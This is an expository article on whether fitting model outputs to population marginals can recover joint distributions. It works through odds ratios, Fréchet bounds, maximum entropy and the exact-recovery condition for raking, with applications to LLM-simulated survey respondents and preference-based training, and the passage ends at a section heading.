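# Can calibrating a model's outputs to population marginals recover the correct joint distribution?

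## What are marginals and joint distributions, and where do language models meet them?

The marginal distribution, or marginal, of a variable is the distribution of that variable alone. For a survey question, it is the share of people giving each answer. The joint distribution of several variables is the share of people with each combination of values. For a questionnaire, it is the share giving each complete set of answers. Adding up shares in the joint distribution gives the marginals, which are named after the habit of writing those sums in the margins of a table. Recovering the joint distribution from the marginals is harder.

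Language models now often stand in for human populations. To fit a model to a population, researchers adjust it until the shares of its answers to each survey question, or of its choices between pairs of responses, match the shares among people. Those shares are marginals, which record how common each answer is but not which answers come from the same person. A model could match all of them and still get the combinations of answers wrong, so marginals alone are not enough to recover the joint distribution. They can be enough when combined with correct information about dependence, meaning whatever the joint distribution contains beyond its marginals, but that information has to come from another source.

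### One pair of questions, two populations

Suppose a population answers two yes-or-no questions, A and B, in these proportions:

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: yes** | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **A: no** | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The four inner cells are the joint distribution. The totals are the marginals: 60% say yes to A and 50% say yes to B. A conditional distribution is the distribution among people who share some value. About 67% (0.40/0.60) of those who say yes to A also say yes to B, compared with 25% (0.10/0.40) of those who say no to A. Knowing a person's answer to A therefore helps a good deal in guessing their answer to B.

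Now take a different population with the same totals:

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: yes** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| **A: no** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Here half of those who say yes to A also say yes to B, and so do half of those who say no to A. The answers are therefore independent, so each cell is its row total times its column total. A pollster who published one percentage per question would report the same figures for both populations, although 40% of people say yes to both questions in one and 30% in the other.

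The usual measure of dependence in such a table is the odds ratio, which is the product of the agreeing cells (yes-yes and no-no) divided by the product of the disagreeing cells. For the first table it is (0.40 × 0.30)/(0.20 × 0.10) = 6. The odds of a yes to B are 2 to 1 among people who say yes to A and 1 to 3 among people who say no to A, so the first odds are six times the second. An odds ratio of 1 means the two answers are independent, and a value below 1 means that a yes to one question tends to go with a no to the other.

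One number is enough here because the totals determine the rest of the table once one cell is known. If the yes-yes share is x, the other three cells must be 0.60 − x, 0.50 − x and x − 0.10, and x can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50. The odds ratio increases with x, so each odds ratio corresponds to exactly one table. Lin (2026), in *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation*, traces this observation to the statistician Yule in 1900 and proves the general version for any number of yes-or-no questions, provided that every combination of answers has some positive share. Any set of marginals (short of 0% or 100%) can then be combined with any dependence structure, and the two together determine one joint distribution.

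As the number of questions grows, the marginals supply a rapidly shrinking share of the joint distribution. A joint distribution over N yes-or-no questions has 2^N − 1 free numbers, and the marginals supply N of them. For ten questions, that is 10 out of 1,023. Of the remaining 1,013, only 45 concern pairs of questions, and the rest describe how three or more answers go together. So even a complete list of pairwise associations can leave the joint distribution undetermined. *Characterization of multi-way binary tables with uniform margins and fixed correlations* (2026) notes that, given the marginals, a correlation or an odds ratio determines the joint distribution of two variables, but with more variables such measures only narrow the set of possible joint distributions.

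KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence and total variation both measure how far apart two whole distributions are. KL divergence is the sum, over all cells, of P × log(P/Q), where P and Q are the shares that the two distributions give to the cell. It is zero only when the distributions are equal. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.086 from the first table to the second and about 0.093 in the opposite direction, so the order matters. Total variation is easier to picture. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the cells' shares, which equals the smallest share of people who would have to change cells to turn one table into the other, in this case 20%. Both measures are zero between the marginals of the two tables.

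### What more data can and cannot settle

A quantity is identified if the stated assumptions and an unlimited amount of the available kind of data would determine it uniquely. If one million people answer question A and a different million answer question B, the share answering yes to each will be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point, but the share who would answer yes to both will still be undetermined. Linked data, meaning records in which several answers are known to come from the same person, can determine it. A few hundred people who answered both questions would give a usable estimate.

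Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, consider a simulation of financial vulnerability that needs the share of people with both credit-card debt and a car loan. That share was 28.0% in linked answers from a 2019 US survey, but the separate prevalences of the two debts would have allowed anything from 0 to 40.6%. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they merge two datasets with no respondents in common. As *Statistical Matching using Fractional Imputation* (2015) explains, they often assume conditional independence, which means that two variables are unrelated among people who share the same value of a third. The dependence between the two variables in the resulting joint distribution then comes from that assumption.

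*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) shows that matching marginals does not generally recover the joint distribution, and proves a condition under which it does. In an extreme example, half of one population answers yes to both of two questions and half answers no to both. In another population, everyone answers yes to exactly one question, with half choosing each. Every marginal is 50% in each population, but no pattern of answers occurs in both. The paper's theorem concerns adjusting a starting distribution to known marginals while changing it as little as possible in KL divergence, as the standard survey method of raking does. If the starting distribution differs from the human one only by factors attached to single answers, so that its dependence is already right, adjusting it to the true marginals recovers the human joint distribution exactly. Checking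 the marginals cannot confirm that this condition holds.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" has two established uses that are easy to confuse here, since both apply to percentages that come out of a model.

In survey statistics, calibration means adjusting a sample to match known population figures. If 50% of a sample but 60% of the population say yes to A, weighting each yes respondent by 1.2 and each no respondent by 0.8 corrects the mismatch. *A note on joint calibration estimators for totals and quantiles* (2023) describes the general aim as finding new weights that stay as close as possible to the original ones and reproduce the known totals exactly. Calibration can change an estimate substantially. In *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a survey of 4,364 married women recruited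 through Twitter, 46% of whom had kept their surname. Raking to US population figures lowered the estimate to 26%. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which models the answer within small population cells and then averages the cells by their population sizes, gave 29%. Calibrating a language model to marginals is calibration in the same sense, whether the adjustment is to weights, outputs or the model's parameters.

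In forecasting, calibration means that events happen as often as predicted, so it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A forecaster who gives every respondent a 60% chance of saying yes to A and a 50% chance of saying yes to B is perfectly calibrated on each question in both of the populations above. But 40% of people say yes to both questions in one population and 30% do in the other, so calibration on each question alone cannot determine the joint distribution.

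In weather forecasting, correcting each variable separately may distort or remove the dependence between variables, as Lakatos (2026) notes in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*. In the paper's example, forecasts of electricity generation and demand can each be well calibrated while the forecast risk of a shortfall is far too low. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) compared two methods that only reorder the same single-variable forecasts, so their single-variable calibration plots are identical. A test aimed at dependence rejected both methods.

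When a language model returns "60% yes", the number may be the probability that one person says yes or the share of a population that would. Wu and Xiao treat these as different quantities whose agreement needs checking against data. They add that if each person answered only once, a 60% share could reflect stable differences between people or a 60% chance within each person, and such data cannot distinguish the two.

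### Where language models come in

The most direct case is the simulated respondent, a set of survey answers that a language model generates in the role of a person. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) describes how this is usually done. A researcher gives the model a demographic description, such as a woman in her thirties, has it fill in a questionnaire, and repeats this with many descriptions to build a synthetic population for opinion polls, market research or social science experiments. Kumagae and Kaneko note that most earlier work asked the model each question separately. Among simulated people with the same description, the answers to different questions are then paired at random. If every simulated person had the same description, a model that matched the 60% and 50% marginals exactly would produce the second table above, whatever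 the true joint distribution was. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) gives a political example in which a model gets the support for each of two policies about right but misses that supporters of one tend to oppose the other.

Training and testing models to reflect a population's spread of views raises the same issue. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, called a model distributionally pluralistic if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as the reference population is. They describe such a model as "well-calibrated" to the population, which is the survey statistician's sense of the word. The more common name is now distributional alignment: making the distribution of a model's outputs match the distribution of views in a population. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking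 Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, turned it into a formula:

misalignment = average over groups g and questions q of ½ Σ |human share − model share|

The sum runs over the possible answers to question q, so each term is the total variation between two marginals, and zero is a perfect score. If a model gives yes a probability of 55% on A and 50% on B, and the human shares are 60% and 50%, it scores (0.05 + 0)/2 = 0.025. A model that behaves like the independent table scores zero against the first population, because no term in the formula involves two questions.

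The formula averages over groups, which guards against one kind of error. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose some option. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall 50% exactly, but its total variation distance from the true distribution is 0.6 within each group. The overall share is a marginal that leaves out one variable, group membership. Meister and colleagues' measure would detect the swap if it included both groups, but it would not measure how one person's answers to several questions are related.

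Training data for this purpose often has the same limit. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses questions from the quiz show *Family Feud*, along with tallies of people's answers. For one question, 49 of 100 people answered magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. The tally doesn't show how those 49 people answered any other question.

Marginals also appear when chat models are trained on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people two responses to a prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model that scores responses. They usually assume, following Bradley and Terry, that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores, through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−difference)). Suppose A and B are two such comparisons,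 and 60% of people prefer the first response in A and 50% in B. The fitted score differences are about 0.41 for A and 0 for B, and they are the same for both tables. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with a small ensemble intended to match the observed vote fraction on each pair. This preserves how much people disagree about each pair, but each vote fraction is still a marginal.

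Linked choices from the same user would help, but they are scarce. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that a platform may collect many comparisons overall and still struggle to get repeated ones from any one user. Comparisons of two responses at a time also seem to be insufficient. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, cites a result that when annotators differ in their preferences, pairwise choices alone do not identify how those preferences are distributed, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed.

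## How much do the marginals alone determine?

A questionnaire with m questions and K possible answers to each has K^m complete sets of answers. Their shares must add up to 1, so the joint distribution has K^m − 1 free numbers. Each marginal supplies K − 1 of them, because its last share follows from the others, and all the marginals together supply m(K − 1). With ten yes-no questions, the marginals supply 10 of the 1,023 free numbers, as given earlier. With ten questions on a five-point scale, they supply 40 of 9,765,624.

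*Categorical Distributions of Maximum Entropy under Marginal Constraints* (Loukas and Chung, 2022) gives the general rule for any mixture of known shares. Each known share is a sum of cells, so it gives one linear equation. The number of values left undetermined is the number of cells minus the number of equations that don't follow from the others. Logically impossible combinations, such as never having voted and having voted last year, don't count as cells, so ruling them out can sometimes supply part of the information that linked data would otherwise provide.

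Very detailed marginals can still leave most of the joint distribution undetermined. Liley, Higgins and Cowan (2025), in *Calibration of answer probabilities in verbal autopsies by internal consistency*, study interviews in which relatives of a dead person answer standard questions so that an algorithm can infer the cause of death. Suppose researchers know how often each complete set of answers occurs and how often each cause of death occurs, but have no records that contain both. With s questions, three possible answers to each and r causes, there are about 3^s × r unknowns and 3^s + r constraints. For ten questions and five causes, that is roughly 295,000 unknowns and 59,000 constraints. Liley and colleagues prove that this information does not identify even the probability of a yes to a single question given a cause of death. Identification becomes possible with an added assumption about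 the joint distribution, namely that the questions fall into blocks that are independent of one another among deaths from the same cause. Essentially, three such blocks are needed, each at least as large as the number of causes.

### Fréchet bounds

Counting leaves out one helpful fact, which is that shares cannot be negative. Let a and b be the shares of people who say yes to A and to B, and let x be the share who say yes to both. The other three cells are a − x, b − x and 1 − a − b + x. Requiring all four to be zero or more gives the Fréchet bounds:

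max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(a, b)

In the two-question example, a is 0.60 and b is 0.50, so x lies between 0.10 and 0.50. The lower bound is above zero because 60% and 50% add up to 110%, so at least 10% of people must say yes to both questions. When x is 0.10, nobody says no to both, and only one in six of the people who say yes to A also say yes to B. When x is 0.50, everyone who says yes to B also says yes to A, and five in six of the people who say yes to A also say yes to B. The correlation between the answers ranges from −0.82 to +0.82. Every value in between belongs to some joint distribution with the same marginals. The set of all such distributions is called a Fréchet class, a term used in *Copula-like inference for discrete bivariate distributions with rectangular supports* (Kojadinovic and Martini, 2023).

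The gap between the upper and lower bounds always equals the smallest of a, 1 − a, b and 1 − b, which is 0.40 here. The gap is zero only when one of the shares is 0 or 1. For example, if nobody says yes to A, nobody says yes to both.

When either share is close to 0% or 100%, the overlap can only fall in a narrow range. If 2% of people say yes to A and 50% say yes to B, between 0 and 2% say yes to both. That is precise enough for someone who only needs the size of the overlap in the whole population, but useless to someone who wants to know about the 2%, since anywhere from none to all of them could say yes to B.

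Small uncertainties also add up over many questions. If 95% of people say yes to each of ten questions, then between 90% and 95% say yes to both questions in any pair. But the share who say yes to all ten could be from 50% to 95%. If the answers were independent, it would be about 60%.

### Sklar's theorem

For continuous quantities such as income, there is a general theorem about how little the marginals restrict dependence. Replace each person's value by its percentile rank, so that someone who earns more than 80% of people gets 0.8. The joint distribution of several such ranks is called a copula. Sklar's theorem of 1959 states that every joint distribution consists of its marginals and a copula:

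F(x, y) = C(F_X(x), F_Y(y))

Here F(x, y) is the share of people with at most x on one variable and at most y on the other, F_X and F_Y are the corresponding shares for each variable alone, and C is the copula. If both variables are continuous, only one copula fits a given joint distribution. Conversely, any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution. For example, given the distributions of income and working hours, one can pair the highest incomes with the longest hours, pair them with the shortest hours, or pair incomes and hours at random, all without changing either marginal.

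Survey answers are discrete, so their joint distribution does not determine a unique copula, as Geenens (2019) explains in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*. If 40% of people say no and 60% say yes, the percentile ranks take only two values, 0.4 and 1. The joint distribution of two yes-no answers therefore fixes the copula at only one interior point, and infinitely many copulas pass through that point. Even when the two answers are independent, some of these copulas have strong dependence away from that point. Geenens concludes that one can learn little about the dependence between discrete answers from a copula fitted to them, and favours the odds ratio for two-by-two tables.

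Larger tables need a set of odds ratios. Kojadinovic and Martini represent them with a table that has the same odds ratios but uniform marginals. This table exists whenever every cell of the original is above zero. For the example with an odds ratio of 6, a formula in Lin gives about 35.5% in each agreeing cell and 14.5% in each disagreeing cell. Combining that table with the original marginals of 60% and 50% recovers the original joint distribution.

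Lin's result showed that the useful half of Sklar's theorem still holds for survey answers. For two yes/no questions, the Fréchet bounds limit the share of respondents who answer yes to both, but marginals strictly between 0 and 1 do not limit the odds ratio.

### Two debts, and the practice of statistical matching

The range of 0 to 40.6% in Wu and Xiao's debt example comes from these bounds. Among 3,360 members of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, 52.1% had credit-card debt and 40.6% had a car loan. These shares add up to less than 100%, so it is possible that nobody had both, and at most 40.6% could have had both. If the two kinds of debt were independent, 21.1% would have had both.

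Suppose a researcher also has two linked tables, one for credit-card debt and investment ownership and another for car loans and investment ownership, but no table with both debts. The usual approach is to assume that the two debts are conditionally independent given investment ownership. The researcher multiplies the two debt shares within owners and within non-owners, then averages the products, weighted by group size. This gives 21.2%, against 28.0% in the linked answers, so the estimate is about a quarter too low. The language model that Wu and Xiao tested gave an even lower estimate, about 16% or 17%. Conditional independence requires an odds ratio of 1 between the debts inside each group, but the survey's odds ratios were 2.7 and 3.7. The extra tables also did not narrow the bounds on this overlap.

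Combining surveys in this way is called statistical matching or data fusion. Often the researcher matches each household in an income survey to the most similar household in a consumption survey and copies over its spending. *Data Fusion for Joining Income and Consumption Information* (2020) points out that most such methods implicitly make the same assumption, and credits Sims with noticing this in 1972. The assumption is easy to forget because the resulting file looks like linked data. *Statistical matching of non-Gaussian data* (2019) calls the assumption strong and untestable. Neither survey measures both income and spending for any household, so the two files can't be used to check it.

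Other assumptions can replace conditional independence. *Statistical Matching using Fractional Imputation* uses an instrumental variable, which here means a variable in both files that is related to one of the unmatched answers but adds no information about the other once the first is known. If such a variable exists, it identifies the joint distribution. Whether it exists also depends on the joint distribution.

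Collecting some linked records is more reliable. *Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information* (2015) calls these records "glue" and tests their value on a HarperCollins survey of 4,000 people, relating e-book reader ownership to weekly hours of reading. Even when each variable was linked separately to gender, age, work status and income, the upper and lower bounds on each of the table's six cells were still 16 to 17 percentage points apart.

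### Which richer marginals are enough?

A marginal need not describe a single answer. It can be the distribution of any number computed for each person, including one that mixes several answers, and then it can carry information about dependence. The variance of a sum shows how:

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y)

The marginals of X and Y determine Var(X) and Var(Y), and the distribution of X + Y determines Var(X + Y). The covariance then follows from the identity Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y).

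The Cramér–Wold theorem extends this idea to the whole joint distribution. Two populations have the same joint distribution if every linear combination of the variables (X + Y, X − 3Y and so on) has the same distribution in both. In general this takes infinitely many combinations, but fewer are needed if the shape of the distribution is known. For elliptical distributions, which include the normal distribution, *A Cramér-Wold theorem for elliptical distributions* (2022) shows that any three different combinations are enough for two variables. For d variables, (d² + d)/2 suitable combinations are enough, or 55 for ten variables. *A Cramér-Wold theorem for mixtures* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2024) shows that (2m − 1)(d² + d − 2)/2 + 1 suitable combinations are enough for populations made up of m normally distributed groups. For two groups, this is 7 combinations with two variables and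 163 with ten.

For yes-no answers, the distribution of a single weighted combination can be enough to determine the joint distribution. Code yes as 1 and no as 0, and compute A + 2B for each person. The result is 0 for two noes, 1 for a yes to A only, 2 for a yes to B only and 3 for two yeses, so the distribution of A + 2B gives the share of people with each pair of answers. *A quantitative Heppes Theorem and multivariate Bernoulli distributions* (2022) proves that almost any choice of weights works when the possible values are known in advance. With two questions, the only exceptions are multiples of A, B, A + B and A − B. A + B fails on its own because it gives the same total for people who said yes only to A and people who said yes only to B.

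The theorem is less useful than it sounds, because computing A + 2B for a person requires both of that person's answers, and a dataset with both answers is already linked. It helps when the combination is measured directly.

A composite question such as "Do you have both credit-card debt and a car loan?" measures the yes-yes cell, and the two marginals then determine the rest of the table. Each respondent combines the two facts before replying, so a pollster could recover a two-by-two table from three separate samples with no respondents in common. The number of composite questions needed grows quickly, however. Ten yes-no questions require one for every set of two or more, or 1,013 in total, which is also the number of free parameters that remain once the ordinary marginals are fixed. Composite questions also suit facts better than opinions, since people may judge two policies together differently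 from how they judge each one alone.

Shi and Estep (2026), in *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration*, tested indirect measurements of this kind in a simulation. The hidden population had two variables, x and y, and two peaks. One peak held 70% of the population, with x and y unrelated, and the other held 30%, with a correlation of 0.7. The procedure used only the separate distributions of x·e^(−θy), a formula for radioactive decay, for up to 12 values of θ between 0.01 and 1, with no joint observations of x and y. It reweighted a starting distribution, in which x and y were independent, until it matched each of these distributions.

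The procedure recovered both the covariance and the two peaks. Increasing the constraints from one to seven clearly improved the result, but increasing them to twelve added little. Seven constraints with small θ worked better than seven with large θ, where the formula's output shrinks towards zero. When Shi and Estep began from a distribution centred far from the truth, the procedure still found the correct main peak, but the result was less accurate and had more artefacts. The experiment therefore does not show that twelve such constraints identify a joint distribution. The Cramér–Wold theorem gives no guarantee here either, because the decay formula is not a linear combination. The experiment does show that one-dimensional data can contain a lot of information about dependence if each measurement mixes the variables. Calibrating to the separate distributions of x and y would have left them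 independent, as they were in the starting distribution.

### Two-way tables leave three-way structure open

Survey organisations often publish cross-tabulations, which give the joint distribution of two questions at a time. A complete set of them settles every pair. It does not settle how three answers go together, as these two populations show:

| Answers to A, B and C | Population 1 | Population 2 |
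|---|---|---|
| Yes to all three | 12.5% | 18.75% |
| Yes to two (each of 3 patterns) | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Yes to one (each of 3 patterns) | 12.5% | 18.75% |
| No to all three | 12.5% | 6.25% |

In both populations, the table for any two of the questions, summed over the third, has 25% in each cell, so every pair of answers looks independent. In population 1, all three answers are independent. In population 2, A and B agree for three quarters of the people who say yes to C (an odds ratio of 9) and disagree for three quarters of those who say no (an odds ratio of 1/9). These two patterns cancel when the groups are pooled.

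Lin measures this with a three-way coefficient, equal to one eighth of the difference between the logarithms of those two odds ratios. It is zero in population 1 and about 0.55 in population 2. This coefficient is the only number the pairwise tables leave undetermined, and depending on its value, the share who say yes to all three questions can be anywhere from 0 to 25%. With ten questions, even a complete set of three-way tables would supply only 175 of the 1,023 free numbers.

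### Maximum entropy picks one joint distribution

A researcher who has only marginals but needs a complete joint distribution must choose one somehow. The best-known rule is to take the distribution with the greatest entropy, defined as

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all cells and p is the share in each. Entropy is highest when people are spread evenly over the cells. Loukas and Chung prove that among all joint distributions with a given set of marginals, exactly one has the greatest entropy. If only single-question marginals are known, it is the one in which all answers are independent. In the two-question example, the independent table has an entropy of 1.37 and the table with an odds ratio of 6 has 1.28, so the rule selects the independent one and puts the yes-yes share at 30%. Given the pairwise tables of the three-question example, it selects population 1.

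Loukas and Chung defend the rule partly by counting the ways to assign a fixed number of people to the cells. More of these assignments produce the distribution with the greatest entropy than any other distribution. With 100 people, about 4,600 times as many assignments produce the independent table as the one with an odds ratio of 6. If every assignment were equally likely beforehand, the independent table would be a much better guess, and its advantage would grow with the number of people.

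But that conclusion depends on assuming that people are assigned to cells at random, which isn't true of debts or opinions. People who borrow for one purpose often borrow for another, and political views are correlated. In the debt example, maximum entropy gives 21.1% from the two marginals. With the two investment tables added, it gives 21.2%, the same as conditional independence. Both are well short of 28.0%.

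Maximum entropy selects a unique joint distribution, but this doesn't mean the marginals identify the true one, since other joint distributions have the same marginals. If two populations have the same marginals but different dependence, maximum entropy gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong for at least one. It is a sensible default when a decision requires a joint distribution and nothing is known about the dependence, but it provides no evidence about what the dependence is.

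Entropy also equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, in which every cell has the same share. Maximising entropy therefore means starting from a uniform table and changing it as little as possible to match the marginals. The result depends on the starting table. If we start instead from the table with an odds ratio of 6, which already has the right marginals, the same rule changes nothing and the yes-yes share stays at 40%.

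## When does raking recover the true joint distribution?

Raking makes this kind of minimal adjustment, and survey organisations routinely use it to bring a sample into line with census totals. It starts from a table called the seed, which in most surveys is the sample itself. The sample contains linked answers, so it provides some evidence about dependence. If every cell of the seed is above zero, raking to the true marginals recovers the true joint distribution if and only if the seed's dependence is already correct.

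W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan introduced the method in *On a Least Squares Adjustment of a Sampled Frequency Table* (1940). According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Deming, W. Edwards*, they were helping the US Bureau of the Census make a table of sample counts agree with its totals for the whole population.

### Three runs of the algorithm

With two questions, each round of raking has two steps:

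1. Multiply every cell in a row by the row's known total divided by its current total.
2. Do the same for every column.

The second step usually disturbs the row totals, so the rounds continue until the table stops changing. With more questions, each round has one step per question.

In the two-question example, the truth is 40% yes to both, 20% yes to A only, 10% yes to B only and 30% no to both. The known marginals are 60% yes to A and 50% yes to B. Suppose a survey finds 40%, 10%, 20% and 30% instead. Its marginals are the wrong way round, with 50% yes to A and 60% yes to B, but its odds ratio is the true one, 6. Raking then proceeds as follows:

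| | Yes to both | Yes to A only | Yes to B only | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 40.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Round 1, after matching A | 48.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Round 1, after matching B | 37.5% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| After round 2 | 39.6% | 19.4% | 10.4% | 30.6% |
| After round 3 | 39.9% | 19.9% | 10.1% | 30.1% |
| Limit | 40.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |

Raking converges to the true joint distribution here. The error in the yes-yes cell shrinks by a factor of about six each round. In *Auxiliary information*, Albertus and Berthet (2018) describe this kind of geometric convergence as the general rule.

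If the seed has 25% in every cell, one round of raking produces the independent table, with 30% saying yes to both. A third seed has 45% in each agreeing cell and 5% in each disagreeing cell, for an odds ratio of 81. Raking turns it into a table with 48.1% saying yes to both, 11.9% to A only, 1.9% to B only and 38.1% to neither. All three results have exactly the right marginals.

### What raking keeps

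Every step multiplies a cell by a factor that depends on one answer only. However many rounds there are, the result therefore has the form

Q(a, b) = P(a, b) × r(a) × c(b)

where P is the seed, Q is the raked table, and r and c collect the row and column factors. In the odds ratio, r(yes), r(no), c(yes) and c(no) each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel. A seed with an odds ratio of 6 gives a raked table with an odds ratio of 6, and the same goes for 1 and 81. Since two marginals and an odds ratio determine a two-by-two table, nothing else about the seed affects the result.

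The cancellation also occurs with longer questionnaires. Huang and colleagues prove that raking preserves the odds ratio between any two questions among people who gave the same answers to all the others. Raking also preserves three-way and higher coefficients, which compare such odds ratios.

Raking does not preserve correlations. In the third run, the correlation falls from 0.80 in the seed to 0.74 in the result. Geenens (2023), in *Towards a universal representation of statistical dependence*, argues that correlation is the wrong measure of dependence for yes-no answers because the marginals restrict which values it can take. With marginals of 90% and 50%, for example, it cannot exceed 0.33. A researcher who compares a raked table's correlations with the seed's will find changes even when the dependence is intact.

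Franguridi, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models with Nonignorable Attrition*, show why a single step of raking changes the table as little as possible in KL divergence. They split the divergence in two:

KL(Q‖P) = KL between the row marginals + average KL between the distributions within each row

Fixing the row totals fixes the first term. The second term is zero if the proportions within each row don't change, and multiplying a whole row by one number preserves them. So each step makes the smallest change that satisfies its own marginal. Csiszár proved in 1975 that, for tables with finitely many cells, repeating these steps leads to the closest table that satisfies all the marginals, and Shi and Estep build on that result.

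Deming and Stephan claimed that their procedure minimised a chi-square distance from the sample. Albertus and Berthet recount that Stephan noticed the mistake two years later. In 1968, Ireland and Kullback proved that the procedure minimises KL divergence instead.

### The condition for exact recovery

Let T be the true joint distribution of m answers, y₁ to yₘ. Raking to the true marginals recovers T exactly if T differs from the seed only by one factor for each answer:

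T(y) = P(y) × f₁(y₁) × f₂(y₂) × … × fₘ(yₘ)

Here is a proof. The raked distribution Q has the same form as T, so log(T/Q) is a sum of terms that each involve a single answer. The average of such a sum depends only on the marginals, which T and Q share, so it is the same whether we weight people by T or by Q. The average is KL(T‖Q) ≥ 0 when weighted by T and −KL(Q‖T) ≤ 0 when weighted by Q. Since these are equal, both must be zero, so T and Q are the same distribution.

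The converse also holds when all cells are positive. If raking reaches T, then T has this form, because raking produces only distributions of this form.

In the first run, dividing the true cells by the seed's gives 1, 2, ½ and 1. Doubling the cells where people say no to B and halving the cells where they say no to A produces all four ratios. For the seed with an odds ratio of 81, the ratios are about 0.89, 4, 2 and 0.67. No row and column factors can produce these, because the ratios for the two agreeing cells would need to have the same product as the ratios for the two disagreeing cells, and the products are 0.59 and 8.

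Raking to two-way tables as well relaxes this condition. The true joint distribution can then differ from the seed by factors that depend on pairs of answers, so the seed only needs the correct interactions among three or more answers.

### Splitting the error that remains

When the condition fails, the same averaging argument shows how much of the error raking can remove. Let Q_t be the seed raked to the true marginals, and let Q_a be the seed raked to some other marginals, perhaps estimates. The logarithm of Q_t/Q_a is again a sum of single-answer terms. T and Q_t share their marginals, so its average over T equals its average over Q_t, which is KL(Q_t‖Q_a). Adding the average of log(T/Q_t) over T gives the identity that Huang and colleagues prove:

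KL(T‖Q_a) = KL(T‖Q_t) + KL(Q_t‖Q_a)

The first term on the right is the dependence error, which remains no matter how accurate the marginals are. The second is the error from wrong marginals.

If the marginals in question are the seed's own, raking changes nothing and Q_a is simply P. The identity then becomes

KL(T‖P) = KL(T‖Q_t) + KL(Q_t‖P)

Raking to exact marginals removes the last term and leaves the other, so it can never increase the KL divergence from the truth to the estimate. The three runs divide up like this:

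| Seed's odds ratio | KL from truth to seed | Removed by raking | Left after raking | Final yes-yes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0 | 40.0% |
| 1 | 0.106 | 0.020 | 0.086 | 30.0% |
| 81 | 0.178 | 0.053 | 0.124 | 48.1% |

The guarantee covers the table as a whole, so raking can still make an individual cell less accurate. The third seed put 45% in the yes-yes cell, five points above the truth, and raking raised that to 48.1%, about eight points above.

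Small mistakes in the marginals usually matter much less than wrong dependence. If the seed has the right odds ratio but the researcher believes that 57% of people say yes to A, when the true figure is 60%, the divergence is about 0.002. Assuming independence with perfect marginals gives a divergence of 0.086, roughly forty times as large. Bad enough marginals can still do harm, because Huang and colleagues' identities imply that raking improves on the seed only when Q_a is closer to Q_t than the seed is, measured by KL divergence from Q_t.

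### What the condition means for a sample

Survey researchers rarely know how their seed differs from the truth, but they often have some idea of who responds. Let s(y) be the chance that a person with answers y ends up in the sample, and S the overall response rate. In a very large sample, the observed shares are

P(y) = T(y) × s(y)/S

so the ratio of truth to seed is S/s(y). Raking therefore recovers the truth if the chance of being observed is a product of separate factors, one for each answer.

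The seed in the first run could have come from a survey with a response rate of 10% among people who say yes to both questions, 5% among those who say yes only to A, 20% among those who say yes only to B, and 10% among those who say no to both. Saying no to A doubles the chance of responding and saying no to B halves it, regardless of the other answer. Raking completely corrects this selection, even though it is severe, with response rates that vary fourfold.

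The third seed needs response rates of 11.25%, 2.5%, 5% and 15%. People whose two answers agree respond much more often, perhaps because the survey appeals to those with a consistent outlook. In general,

odds ratio in the sample = true odds ratio × odds ratio of the response rates

and here that is 6 × 13.5 = 81. Raking corrects the separate tendencies to respond and leaves the 13.5 untouched. A larger sample would only estimate the wrong odds ratio more precisely.

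If everyone has the same chance of responding, the condition holds and the only remaining error is sampling error. Si and Zhou (2019) warn in *Bayes-raking* that this error can be large in small samples, because raking keeps the sample's associations as they are. In the two-question example, though, a random sample of 200 people gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 11 for the odds ratio, which after raking corresponds to a yes-yes share of about 37% to 43%. Without raking, the interval for that share would be about 33% to 47%, and the marginals alone limited it to 10% to 50%.

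Most surveys instead rake age, sex and education to census marginals to estimate an opinion whose marginal is unknown. Raking then has no factor for the opinion, so the condition is stricter. Among people with the same age, sex and education, the chance of responding must not depend on the opinion. That chance must also still be a product of separate factors for age, sex and education. If young men without a degree respond even less than those three factors would predict, raking to the three marginals will leave them underrepresented. Si and Zhou therefore recommend adjusting for every variable, and every combination of variables, that affects who takes part. This requires population figures for the combinations, which often do not exist. MRP has the same problem because it needs the size of every population cell.

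### Panels with dropout

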